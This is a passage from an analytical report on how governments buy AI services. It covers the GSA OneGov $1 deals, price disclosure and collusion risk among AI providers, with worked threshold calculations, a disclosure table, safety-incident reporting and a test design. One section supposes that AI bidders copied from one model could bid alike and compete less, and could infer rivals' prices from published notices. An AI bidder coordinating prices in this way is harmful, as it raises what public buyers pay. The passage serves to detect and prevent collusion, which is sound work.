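OpenAI says its new terms took effect on 1 October and also removed a standard fee of $15 per user a month. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic's new terms followed in late October. Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google's offer ran out in mid-November before the company extended it.

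Anthropic therefore followed OpenAI's published terms twice, once when the price fell to $1 and again when the $1 offers ended. This doesn't show that publication caused either change, because GSA negotiated with both companies and the $1 offers were temporary from the start. In *The coming AI reckoning*, Garland (2026) calls these offers "buy-in" deals and fears that agencies will struggle to leave a provider once their staff depend on it. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* describes how Microsoft gave agencies a free security upgrade that later left them with little choice but to pay for a subscription. A seller that discounts to make agencies dependent would raise its price later whether or not its rivals could see that price.

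The published discounts also don't show which provider costs less for a given job. Suppose one provider lists its model at $10 per million tokens and takes off 50 percent, while another lists its model at $6 and takes off 40 percent. Agencies then pay $5 and $3.60 per million tokens. If the first model needs 400,000 tokens to translate a batch of letters and the second needs 700,000, the batch costs $2.00 with the first and $2.52 with the second. Wilkinson reports a complaint from Gartner, a research firm, that providers don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. The transaction price worth comparing is therefore the cost of a finished piece of work that the buyer accepts, which GSA's page doesn't show.

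GSA already publishes the main discounts but gives the detailed discount sheet only to government users who log in. Agencies must still follow normal competition rules when they order, so some may pay less than the published price. According to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, some agencies have used the deals to negotiate their own contracts, which is how price information is supposed to help buyers.

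The OpenAI deal may include a term that could hurt other buyers. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the deal includes "most-favored pricing protections", though GSA's press release doesn't mention them. Such clauses usually oblige a seller to give one customer any lower price it gives to comparable customers. That makes it more expensive for the seller to offer anyone else a discount, as it was for the concrete plant whose regular customers would all ask for the same discount.

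### How far this resembles Danish concrete

As in Denmark, a few firms make most of the sales, and an authority publishes each firm's discounts under its name. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the four largest firms had 81 percent of the market in early 2026. Demirer and colleagues find that closed models, which only the developer or its partners can sell, tend to have higher and steadier prices than open models, which any company can run and sell.

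But new sellers have entered much faster than they could around Aarhus. During 2025 the number of models on sale rose from 253 to 651, and the number of companies making them rose from 43 to 85. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point that year. The four largest firms' share of the market has fallen from about 95 percent in 2023, though it is still high.

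The price of a given level of ability has also fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues estimate a drop of about a thousandfold for the level that led the market in 2023. Du finds that prices halved roughly every 1.1 years for the cheapest group of models but showed almost no trend for the most expensive. Du's method partly causes this contrast, because the top group starts at $5 per million tokens and a model whose price fell below that would leave the group.

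A Danish-style average would not have shown the fall, because customers kept moving to better models and the average price they paid per token hardly changed. To find out whether disclosure is raising prices, a principal therefore has to track the cost of the same work at the same quality.

One provider's model also isn't a perfect substitute for another's. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet handle under 30 percent of the tokens. Most companies that use several models do more than 90 percent of their work on one of them. A secret discount may therefore win much less business for an AI provider than it would have for a concrete plant, which would reduce the temptation to cheat.

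The data on how much price affects use are hard to interpret. According to *State of AI* (2026), a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it can't show how a discount on one model would affect its use. Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling the same model and found that a 10 percent price cut raised use by slightly more than 10 percent.

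On balance, collusion looks less likely among AI providers than among the plants around Aarhus, mainly because new models and new sellers keep disrupting the market. But a particular buyer may have far fewer choices than OpenRouter's customers. A US agency, for example, needs a provider with security approval. Federal use of many open models is also limited because foreign developers make them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. A principal should therefore count the providers that could win its contract.

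### What changes when the bidders are AI

An AI bidder can read every award notice a government has ever published within minutes of the latest one appearing, whereas a plant manager might have missed an issue of the Danish newsletter. Publishing prices somewhere obscure or in an awkward format therefore no longer hides them. An AI bidder can also combine notices to work out prices that none of them states, so whoever checks a notice for leaks before publication should use an AI system too.

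Bidders with different owners may also be copies of one model. They would tend to bid alike and might compete less, as Australian batteries with shared software seem to have done. The principal should therefore ask each bidder, in confidence, what model it runs on. It shouldn't publish the answers, because a seller that knows a rival uses the same model can guess the rival's bid by running its own copy.

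If the principal runs the auction on its own computers, an AI bidder may see only what the principal shows it. The principal can supply the job description and leave out past prices, rivals' names and internet access. Buyers of concrete never had this much control. The principal loses it when companies run their own bidders, because they can save every result and search for more. Even in a closed system, a model may have learned from old award notices during training.

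### Four providers and a monthly award

Suppose a city buys translation every month from four providers whose work is equally good. They all charge the same high price, share the work and earn 25 a month each. As in the earlier example with four sellers, a provider that secretly undercuts the others gains 75 that month, but loses 25 in every later month if they find out. Each provider gives next month's profit a weight of 0.99, which is equivalent to about 0.97 a quarter.

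The threshold formula gives (75 × 0.01)/(0.99 × 25), or about 3 percent a month, as the lowest detection probability that sustains collusion, so the providers need to discover only about one price cut in 33. Hiding the city's awards is unlikely to keep the probability below that, because a provider that suddenly loses its usual quarter of the work will suspect a price cut straight away.

Delaying disclosure doesn't help much either. These providers could sustain collusion even if they discovered every price cut 27 months late. Releasing prices after two more awards is reasonable for an annual contract, but here it would delay them by only two months.

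Buying less often makes much more difference:

| How often the city awards the work | Lowest detection probability per award that sustains collusion |
|---|---|
| Monthly | 3% |
| Quarterly | 9% |
| Yearly | 38% |
| Every three years | None: collusion fails even if rivals always find out |

In this market, prices fall and better models appear every few months. Under a three-year contract, the city could easily lose more from being stuck with an old model at an old price than from collusion. A one-year contract that lets it switch to the provider's newer models and benefit from any cut in list prices is probably a better compromise.

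Rapid change also makes collusion harder. Suppose that each month a new model or a new seller has a 5 percent chance of ending the arrangement, whatever the four providers do. The weight on next month's profit then falls to 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94, and the providers need at least a 19 percent chance of discovering a cut. If the monthly chance is 25 percent, the weight is 0.74. This is below the 0.75 that collusion requires even when rivals discover every cut, so the city could publish everything.

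A new leading model needn't end an agreement, since it often comes from a company that was already selling. So although the leading model on OpenRouter typically lasts only a few months, the true chance of an agreement ending is probably well below 25 percent.

### Who should see what

The table below is a starting point for a service contract. It applies where the law leaves the principal a choice, and it assumes that auditors and the competition authority can see the complete record from the start.

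| Item | Who sees it | When | In what detail | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Each bidder learns its own result; the public learns the name | Result at once; name by the legal deadline, or in a yearly list | Company name; total value only if required | The public can check for favouritism, but a prompt notice shows a ring whose turn it was |
| Winning price | Other buyers, in confidence; later the public | Buyers at once; the public once a year | Buyers see the cost per accepted task; the public sees a rounded average over at least three owners | Other buyers can bargain with it, and the average hides most individual discounts |
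| Losing bids | Auditors and the competition authority; later the public | At once; the public after three years | Complete | They are good evidence of bid rigging but little use to other buyers |
| Quality scores | Each bidder sees its own; everyone sees the test and the pass mark | Own scores with the result; the test before bidding | Reasons for each score, but no rival's points | A loser can improve or complain, and can't work out rivals' prices |
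| Volumes | All bidders see the forecast; the public sees the total | Before bidding; at the end of the year | One figure for the whole purchase, not one per provider | Bidders need it to set a price, but figures per provider show who lost work |
| Safety incidents | People at risk and other customers; then the public | At once; the public as soon as a fix is ready, and within 90 days | Product, version, harm, cause and remedy, without any price | Other people may be using the same faulty product |

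The principal has to check the rows together, because two harmless figures can reveal a third. If a notice gives a total value of $240,000 and the forecast was 120,000 documents, anyone can work out a price of $2 per document. A principal that must publish the value should therefore give bidders only a broad range for the volume.

Quality scores can reveal prices too. Suppose a tender awards up to 60 points for quality and 40 for price, and each bidder's price points are 40 times the lowest bid divided by its own bid. A bidder that offered $2.00 and got 36 price points knows that the lowest bid was $1.80. If the principal also publishes that a rival scored 88 overall and 56 for quality, the bidder can work out that the rival got 32 points for price and bid 40 × 1.80/32, or $2.25.

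In a task auction, the principal should start by telling each bidder only whether it won and whether its work was good enough. Other customers have less use for the price of a single small job, so they lose little if they see only the yearly average. The exception is a marketplace with thousands of auctions a day, where private feedback is worth trying.

### Publishing safety findings

The case for keeping prices secret doesn't extend to safety findings. A safety report does little to help sellers police a price, because it doesn't show what anyone charged. A fault in an AI system can also hurt people who had no part in the purchase. If a translation model leaks confidential letters in one city, every other customer using that version needs to know, and so do the people whose letters it handled. They can't protect themselves with a yearly average or a report that arrives three years later.

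The main objection is that a safety finding can identify the winner. If the city reports that its translation system failed in March and names the product version, rivals learn who held the contract that month, which is all the information a ring needs if its members take turns winning. Leaving out the product's name would avoid this, but other customers wouldn't know whether they were affected.

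The best approach is to test every bidder's product and publish all the safety results, so that a product's appearance in the report doesn't show whether it won. Incidents that occur only in use are harder to report without revealing the winner. Several buyers could report them to a shared public register that names the product and version but not the customer. If there are too few buyers for that, the principal should name the product anyway, because the winner's identity often leaks in other ways and the possible harm from concealing a dangerous fault usually outweighs the possible benefit of hiding who won.

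The principal can reasonably withhold instructions for exploiting a security flaw until the provider has fixed it, as long as the principal warns other customers immediately. The contract should also require the provider to report incidents and penalize it for concealing them, because a provider that expects bad publicity has a reason to hide incidents.

### Testing the rule

None of the evidence on disclosure comes from varying what real AI providers learn about awards, and it is possible that nobody has tried. The experiments with AI bidders used simulated markets, while the field experiment on hiding winners' names was about flowers. A principal that buys enough AI work could run a test of its own:

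1. Divide the work into categories, such as translation, invoice checking and code review, and set a fixed quality standard for each.
2. Record every bid, the cost per accepted task and the number of bidders for at least six months before changing anything.
3. Pair categories that have similar prices and numbers of bidders, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets the new rule. The principal might publish the winning price after each award in one category, and tell bidders only their own results in the other.
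4. Compare how much prices changed in the two groups.
5. Write down in advance how long the test will last, when anyone may look at the results, and what result would end it early.

The comparison group matters even more here than it did in Denmark, because AI prices may be falling anyway. Suppose a task costs $2.00 in both groups before the principal publishes any prices. A year later, it costs $1.80 in the group where prices were published and $1.60 in the other. Publication probably left prices 12.5 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, but a principal that looked only at the first group would see a 10 percent fall.

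A small test can easily miss an effect of this size. Suppose there are 20 categories in each group, and price changes typically differ by about 15 percentage points between categories. The test would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 13 percentage points. To detect a 5-point effect equally reliably, the principal would need about 140 categories in each group, which probably means several public bodies running the test together.

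The two groups can also affect each other when the same providers bid in both. Rivals can use a published price for translating letters to estimate what the provider would charge for translating reports, so prices may change in the secret group too, making the effect of publication look smaller. Keeping related categories together reduces this problem but leaves fewer separate units to compare.

AI bidders that run on the principal's own computers are easier to separate, because the principal can start fresh copies for each category and give them no shared memory. But even a million auctions between copies of one model are evidence about only that model, and the owners' instructions also matter. The principal should repeat the test with different models and instructions before relying on the result.

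A stopping rule protects the principal from reacting to chance. If the principal checked the results every month for 18 months, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, it would have a 60 percent chance of at least one false alarm. It might instead review the results after 6, 12 and 18 months, and stop publishing if two reviews in a row show that prices in the published group have risen by at least 10 percent relative to the other group.

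Sellers will remember what they have learned even if the principal stops disclosing prices, so the principal should disclose little at first and add more gradually. It should also keep some categories under the old rule for several years after the test, because sellers can take a long time to learn to coordinate. Petrol stations in Perth took more than a decade to do so through published prices, though AI bidders may learn faster.

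### Warning signs

Four patterns should make a principal look more closely, although each can have an innocent cause.

| Warning sign | How collusion could cause it | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between high and low prices shrinks | Sellers stop undercutting one another | Buyers shop around more, or bidders run on the same model | Whether the average is rising or falling |
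| The lowest offers disappear | Sellers know that rivals will see and punish a discount | Introductory offers end, or a loss-making seller gives up | Whether the offers had an end date, and whether new customers still get them |
| List and paid prices meet at the higher level | Sellers no longer need secret discounts to win work | Computing capacity is scarce, so nobody needs to discount | Prices for similar work in the group without publication |
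| Sellers win in a regular order | A ring is sharing out the contracts | The last winner is too busy to bid low, or the buyer spreads work to avoid relying on one provider | Whether the order continues when everyone has spare capacity |

The federal AI deals show how these signs can mislead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's $1 offers ended within about a month of each other in the autumn of 2026, and the prices agencies paid moved closer to list price. Both changes are among the listed signs, but both offers had an end date, and a GSA official had said beforehand that prices would "eventually increase".

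Several signs together are more worrying, especially if they appear only where the principal publishes prices. In that case the principal should stop publishing those prices, keep the complete record and take it to the competition authority before questioning the bidders, because questions would warn colluding bidders to hide the evidence.
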